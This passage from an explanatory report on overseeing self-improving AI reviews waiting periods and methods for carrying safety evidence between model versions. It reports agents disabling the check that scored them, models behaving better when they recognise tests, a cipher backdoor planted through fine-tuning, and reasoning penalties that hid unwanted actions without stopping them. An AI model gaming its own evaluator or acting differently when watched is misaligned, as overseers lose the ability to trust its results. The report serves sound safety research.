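| Complete recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; highest security and joint international evaluation |

The commentary also proposes requiring human approval for every major change and separating the stages of the work so that no single system controls the whole loop. This would address the problem of an agent that both edits itself and controls the test.

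A system can seem to fit more than one row of the table. The Darwin Gödel Machine optimised towards a fixed benchmark score, which would place it in the second row, but it also proposed and made changes to its own code, which sounds like the third. The difference matters because only systems in the third row need outside testing.

Regulators would also need to know how much of the work AI systems do. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that frontier laboratories don't systematically report what share of their research is automated, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so the last row of the table doesn't yet describe a known system.

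The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* argues that the more work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, which is the strongest reason to base rules on the AI system's role. Faster research could also leave less time to measure what new models can do and to test safeguards. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, agrees that humans must keep practical control over how AI systems build successors. But it warns that broad limits would treat every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although the practice is old and often harmless. Rules could cover an agent that chooses a successor's training data without covering one that fixes a typing error in the successor's code.

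### A waiting period before the next model

Anthropic adopted a time-based rule in November 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own period.

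A 14-day delay would allow about as much time as METR had to examine Mythos 5.1, which wasn't enough for a full independent assessment. A delay of 60 to 90 days would allow much more, but would take up most of the time between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A delay doesn't guarantee an evaluation, so a useful rule would require the developer to finish certain tests before the delay ends, and would extend the delay if the results were bad.

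The rule also needs to define a new model. Under the EU's broad definition, a much stronger checkpoint could count as the same model as its predecessor, so a developer might claim that the waiting period had already passed. The period would have to restart after any update that significantly increased the model's ability to do AI research. Older models could still help during the waiting period, and an improved scaffold might make one of them considerably more useful without triggering a restart.

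According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic's Michael Sellitto accepts that a legal waiting period would need some means of verification. He also wants risk assessments at the start of training and for internal models, which can be weeks or months ahead of those the public knows about. Evaluators inside the company could check the hashes of models in its research system against the date each waiting period ended. They would need access to the records of internal jobs as well as the models to tell whether a new model had only been tested or had already begun work on its successor.

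## Methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next

Many of the rules in the previous section leave developers to judge how far earlier test results apply to a changed model. A short calculation shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The tests therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of tests.

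Now the model changes, and the developer has time for only 300 new tests, which it also passes. Let $a$ be the value of an old test compared with a new one, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good). Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 1000a + 300, \qquad p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

| Value of an old test, $a$ | Effective number of tests | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
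| 0.2 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 0.38% |
| 1 | 1,300 | 0.23% |

People who disagree about whether old results transfer are in effect disagreeing about $a$. One value rarely suits a whole set of tests, since an edit can affect some results much more than others. The formula also treats old tests as weaker evidence of the same kind as new tests. If the edit has created a new way to fail, the old tests provide no evidence about it, and only the 1.0% in the top row is safe to claim.

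### What could justify a discount

The easiest case is an edit that can't affect the test. If a test used only the weights, and their hashes match in both versions, $a$ is 1.

For other edits, a developer can check how often earlier results held after similar changes. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers and flagged 16 behavioural regressions in 81 comparisons. Only one came from quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. A developer could use such a record to justify a higher $a$ for quantization than for retraining, but results from small classifiers are weak evidence about large language models.

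Predicting which individual results will fail is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for questions that an old model answered correctly and its replacement got wrong. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2 on school maths, flagging the 10% of questions whose confidence scores suggested the highest risk caught 40.0% of these losses, while a signal that compared the two versions caught 26.7%. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1 on a programming test, the confidence scores caught none and the comparison caught 29.4%. A developer therefore can't rely on one such signal to decide which old tests to repeat.

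Measuring how much the behaviour has changed gives a firmer basis. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that two versions respond to the same request with different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or taking an action:

$$D = \Pr_x\big[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

If every failure shows up as its own type of outcome, the new failure rate can't exceed the old one plus $D$. Suppose the developer compares both versions on 10,000 requests and finds no differences. By the rule of three, $D$ is below about 0.03%, so the new failure rate is below about 0.33%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. About 900 clean tests would give the same bound, which corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.9. This method requires no new safety tests, and a program can compare the answers without anyone grading them.

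This only works if the 10,000 requests resemble the original tests. Testing with ordinary customer requests could easily fail to reveal a change in how the model handles dangerous ones. *RADE* also warns that the measure does not detect changes in the content of an answer. The measure would suit an agent that must ask before deleting files better than a chatbot that might give subtly bad medical advice.

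### Regression tests against a frozen version

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. The developer saves the earlier version and a fixed set of tests, runs the old and new versions on those tests, and looks at every case where the new one does worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building a compact test set from core tasks and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. *RADE* adds a fresh set of tests each time, because a system can gradually adapt to a fixed one.

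It helps to change one thing at a time. *SafeEvolve* (2026), a different method from the skill filter of that name, edits a single component of the scaffold and tests the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks, so any clear difference in results comes from that edit.

Regression tests catch problems that averages hide. *Alteron* found versions that were more accurate overall but more often changed their answers after a harmless rewording. *SHE* (2026) found that updates to two protective scaffolds could make attacks less successful while damaging safe behaviour on ordinary tasks. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reported that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure had silently changed, but the model may have produced different code by chance. Running the old version twice shows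 how much variation to expect without any change.

Small test sets are a common weakness. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a loop in which GPT-5.3-Codex proposed changes to the safety instructions around Claude Haiku 4.5. Two versions passed the acceptance test and five failed. One of the accepted versions lowered the share of unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to 0.0%, but with about 90 test items, this is a difference of one item. By the rule of three, 90 items with no unsafe behaviour are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3.3%.

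A regression set also covers only the situations someone thought to test. The fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when asked for code-like answers would have passed any set of ordinary questions, however large.

### Comparing what happens inside two versions

*Model diffing* compares the internal activity of two versions of a model. Researchers feed both versions the same text, record the activity at matching layers, and search for the features that changed most. They then strengthen or weaken those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes. An OpenAI team used this approach to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

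Comparing the internal activity of two versions could reveal a problem that no test question triggers. It works best for adapters and small weight edits, because most features keep their place in the model. A successor with a different design may have no matching layers to compare. Even between similar models, a change in internal activity doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that the same interpretation can fit different networks, and recommend testing after each revision whether an explanation still predicts behaviour.

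The measuring tool can also stop working when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. The researchers fitted each probe to one version of a model, then used it on the next version with the same flagging threshold. The probe flagged safe prompts 2.2 times as often when Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, and 2.7 times as often when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-3-8B. In the worst update, the share of safe prompts flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

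After an update to Mistral-7B, false alarms fell to about a quarter of their earlier rate, but a probe that has become less sensitive may also miss more harmful prompts. A developer who relies on a probe therefore has to recalibrate it on each new version, using prompts that people have already labelled safe or harmful. This takes much less work than a full evaluation, but the probe's old accuracy figures don't apply to the new version either.

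### Auditing agents

A developer can have an AI agent investigate the new version instead of running a fixed list of tests. Egler, Schulman and Carlini tried this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), on models that customers fine-tune through a developer's service. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

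The researchers prepared eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, and audited each 20 times. In one attack, the training data taught the model a cipher, and the model then gave harmful answers only to requests written in that cipher, so an ordinary safety test would have found little wrong. In a published example, the auditor read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask both the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The fine-tuned model answered the question, while the original gave a confused reply.

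The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm. The two columns use alarm thresholds set so that 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models would also raise one.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
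| Questions, data, and a safety test it could adapt to a suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the training data made a large difference because the auditor could use it to decide what to try. When an agent retrains its own model, the operator should therefore keep the training data as well as the new weights.

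The odd 4.2% shows how uncertain the first column is. Each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models, spread over just five models, and one or two unusually high scores can raise the threshold and lower the detection rate. Egler and colleagues add that some false alarms pointed to real weaknesses that harmless training had accidentally caused.

Taking the 56.2% and the 1% at face value, a clean audit multiplies the odds that a model is harmful by

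$$\frac{1-0.562}{1-0.01} \approx 0.44$$

A developer who put the chance of harm at 10% before the audit should still put it at nearly 5% afterwards. That reduction is useful but falls far short of showing that the model is safe. Auditors based on newer models may do better, and the attacks in this experiment were deliberately hard to spot. However, Egler and colleagues had the least success separating harmless fine-tunes from those with slight, accidental losses of safety, and accidental losses are probably the more common problem when an agent modifies itself in good faith.

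### Lists of assumptions

A developer can also write down what each safety claim depends on and recheck only the claims that an edit affects. For example, the claim that a coding agent can't send customer data outside the company might depend on the assumptions that only one tool has internet access, that this tool asks a person for approval, and that the agent can't edit the approval step. A new instruction about code comments affects none of these, so the old evidence still applies. A new tool that downloads software packages violates the first assumption, so the developer has to test the claim again.

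Pu and colleagues apply the same principle to formal proofs, which hold only under their stated assumptions. Anthropic's check of its numbered risk claims before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 was a version of this method.

The weakness is that individually safe edits can be unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One update allows an agent to give Bob access to accounts. Another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob get into the account.

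The researchers let an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools develop through ordinary use, without an attacker, and then tested pairs of updates that were each safe and useful alone. In a simulated banking environment, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) led to unsafe behaviour, compared with 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) in a much broader set of tasks. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present, so testing every pair would have missed them.

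Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten saved items in each of three components, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples that mix components, and one more item would add another 120 combinations. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of which items could interact in ways that matter for safety. After an edit, their system updates only the part of the map around the changed item. The system checks a combination just before the agent acts on it. This reduced the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27%, and the system checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions.

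A language model selects the interactions for the map, so it can miss some. The method also works better for changes to scaffolds and memory than for changes to weights. A new tool's effect on internet access is easy to see, but before the experiments on emergent misalignment, few people would have listed "the model hasn't learned to write insecure code" as an assumption behind its financial advice.

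### Accepting one edit after another

All four methods can make mistakes, and a self-modifying agent gives them many chances to do so. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each harmful edit, and the agent proposes 100 of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer could allow an error rate of only 0.05% for each edit. But a self-modifying agent may have no fixed number of edits. A developer who keeps running tests until the result looks good will also accept too many bad edits.

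Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with both problems. Their name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but they replace its proof of improvement with a statistical certificate. Each proposed edit gets a share of a fixed error budget $\delta$. One possible rule gives the $k$-th edit

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many edits follow. With a budget of 5%, the first edit gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.045%.

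The certificate is *anytime-valid*, meaning the developer can look at the results after every test and stop at any point. The developer starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each task, bets part of the money, say half, that the new version will do better than the old one. The money grows by half if only the new version succeeds, halves if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. When the new version is no better, this bet has no expected profit, so the chance of *ever* turning one dollar into $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. At an error rate of 5%, the total must reach 20 dollars, which takes eight wins in a row. For the tenth edit in the sequence above, it must reach 2,200 dollars, which takes 19 in a row.

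In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a program repeatedly adjust the settings of a numerical calculation. When it accepted any edit that did well in a quick test of eight tasks, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With certificates, it made none, but needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. They also trained an image classifier, and the program accepted the first proposed update because it did better than the old version on 3,941 images and worse on 954. The second update had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the fresh test it did better on 401 images and worse on 405, so the program rejected it.

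The strict budget wasn't always worth using. In the numerical experiment, an ordinary 5% limit for each edit also prevented every bad change and needed fewer comparisons. In four simulated settings, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to at most 0.2%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were edits with no effect. It also rejected more of the useful edits. The 99.4% calculation is a worst case, because a decent test will usually accept clearly harmful edits much less than 5% of the time.

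A certificate covers only the score that was tested, so safety needs its own tests and its own share of the budget. It is also not enough for each version to be "no worse" than the last, because small losses can add up. Wu and colleagues, citing research on medical software, call this problem bio-creep.

The proofs also assume that the test data come from a source the agent doesn't influence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that produces some of its own data and tests, and leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in that case. It notes that a broken assumption voids the certificate, so the developer can no longer rely on it as evidence that the edit is good, although the edit may still be good.

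### The Two-Gate rule

A system can also pass each test and still become harder to improve reliably. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, call this the *utility-learning tension*. An edit that makes the learner more flexible often raises its score at once, because the learner can fit its data better. But a learner that can fit almost anything can also fit noise, so its results on known examples are weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

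Their *Two-Gate rule* accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

$$\hat R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau), \qquad \text{capacity}(\text{new}) \le K$$

Here $\hat R$ is the measured error rate on validation data, $\varepsilon$ is the most that either measurement is likely to be off, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 points and $\tau$ is 1 point, the measured error has to fall by at least 5 points. Even if both measurements are off by 2 points in the new version's favour, the true error still falls by at least 1 point. A learner that starts with 30% errors and can't get below 10% will therefore accept at most 20 edits.

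Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the capacity it can reach has a fixed upper limit. Capacity measures how many different patterns a learner could fit. With such a limit, the developer can also reuse the same validation data for many edits, provided the limit and the margins were set before anyone looked at those data.

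In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a learner without a capacity limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that followed the rule. The difference is modest, and the model was small. Large neural networks often generalise well despite having far more capacity than this theory would allow. Wang and colleagues reply that hundreds of successive edits could build up a risk that a single large model doesn't have, but they haven't shown this in a language-model agent. For such agents, they suggest rough substitutes for capacity, such as the number of saved tools. Limiting saved tools seems sensible anyway, since it also limits how many combinations somebody has to check.

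The Two-Gate rule and the certificates both reject edits whose benefits are too small to measure. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far a scaffold can reliably improve itself. A developer who wants faster self-improvement without more risk therefore has to reduce the resources that testing requires.

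### When the edit changes the test

None of these rules covers an edit to the evaluator, the program or model that does the scoring. Wu and colleagues keep it outside the part the system may modify, and a certificate issued under the old scoring doesn't authorise new scoring. The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score for not faking tool calls came from an agent that had disabled the check. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* also scans the records of test runs for signs of this cheating.

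Evaluators sometimes need fixing. In the *Enmo Safety* experiment, the test rejected a proposal because a missing row of data made one unsafe answer in 89 count as worse than one in 90. The researchers changed the rule to compare only items that both versions had answered, and the proposal then passed. The new rule is better, but they introduced it after seeing which proposal it would help. They recorded both decisions, so readers can judge the change.

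*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets an agent edit its local evaluator only when that evaluator's scores disagree with those of a separate evaluator based on real results. This is a good safeguard as long as the separate evaluator is reliable. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automatic check of whether a robot has grasped an object can miss whatever its sensors don't detect. The robot may then learn the faulty grasp, and restoring the old software won't repair anything the robot has broken.

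After any change to an evaluator, the developer should score the old and new versions of the system with both the old and the new evaluator. If the new system looks better only under the new evaluator, the apparent improvement may come entirely from the change in scoring.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well on those, only the others provide evidence:

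$$n_{\text{eff}} = (1-r)\,n$$

With 1,000 clean tests and $r = 0.9$, the effective number is 100, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. The discount from $r$ applies to new tests as well as old ones, unlike the discount $a$. It can also grow from one version to the next, and GPT-6 Astra mentioned more often than its predecessor that it was being tested.

Such mentions don't give $r$ directly, because a model can mention a test without behaving differently, or recognise one without mentioning it. Training can make mentions less reliable still. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising suspicious reasoning hid the evidence without eliminating the unwanted actions. A new version that mentions tests less often may therefore still recognise them.

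Frozen regression sets are especially vulnerable because their questions may end up in later training data. Developers can keep some tests private and build others from records of real work. They can also compare test results with monitoring data from ordinary use. If a model oversteps its permissions in one of 10,000 tests but in one of 500 real tasks of the same kind, the tests deserve much less weight, whatever the reason for the difference.

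### Is it enough that a system can be corrected?

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin doubt that testing each version is the right goal. They argue that a self-modifying system must also remain *teachable*, meaning that people can still change its behaviour with a limited amount of feedback. A system could pass every current test while gradually becoming harder to correct, and nobody would notice until they tried to correct it. They propose giving a copy of each new version a fixed set of corrections and checking whether the copy applies them to new cases.

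Their own evidence is slight. They trained a small classifier past a preset limit and found that accuracy barely changed, while the benefit of a standard correction fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The results varied by more than 0.003 in both groups, so the drop could easily be chance.

The paper responds to the objection that strict limits on a system's actions are safer by arguing that such limits are necessary but don't keep the system correctable when rules or circumstances change. It accepts that its own rule fails if the system can edit the mechanism that enforces the rule.

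A more serious difficulty is that openness to correction can also help an attacker. Egler and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ten examples made a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. If a few corrections readily change a system's behaviour, a few malicious ones may change it as easily, so who may supply corrections matters as much as whether they work. Correction also comes after the mistake, so it can stop an agent from leaking passwords next week but can't recover the ones that leaked today. A successful correction test describes only the version tested, so the developer has to choose a value for $a$ again after the next edit.
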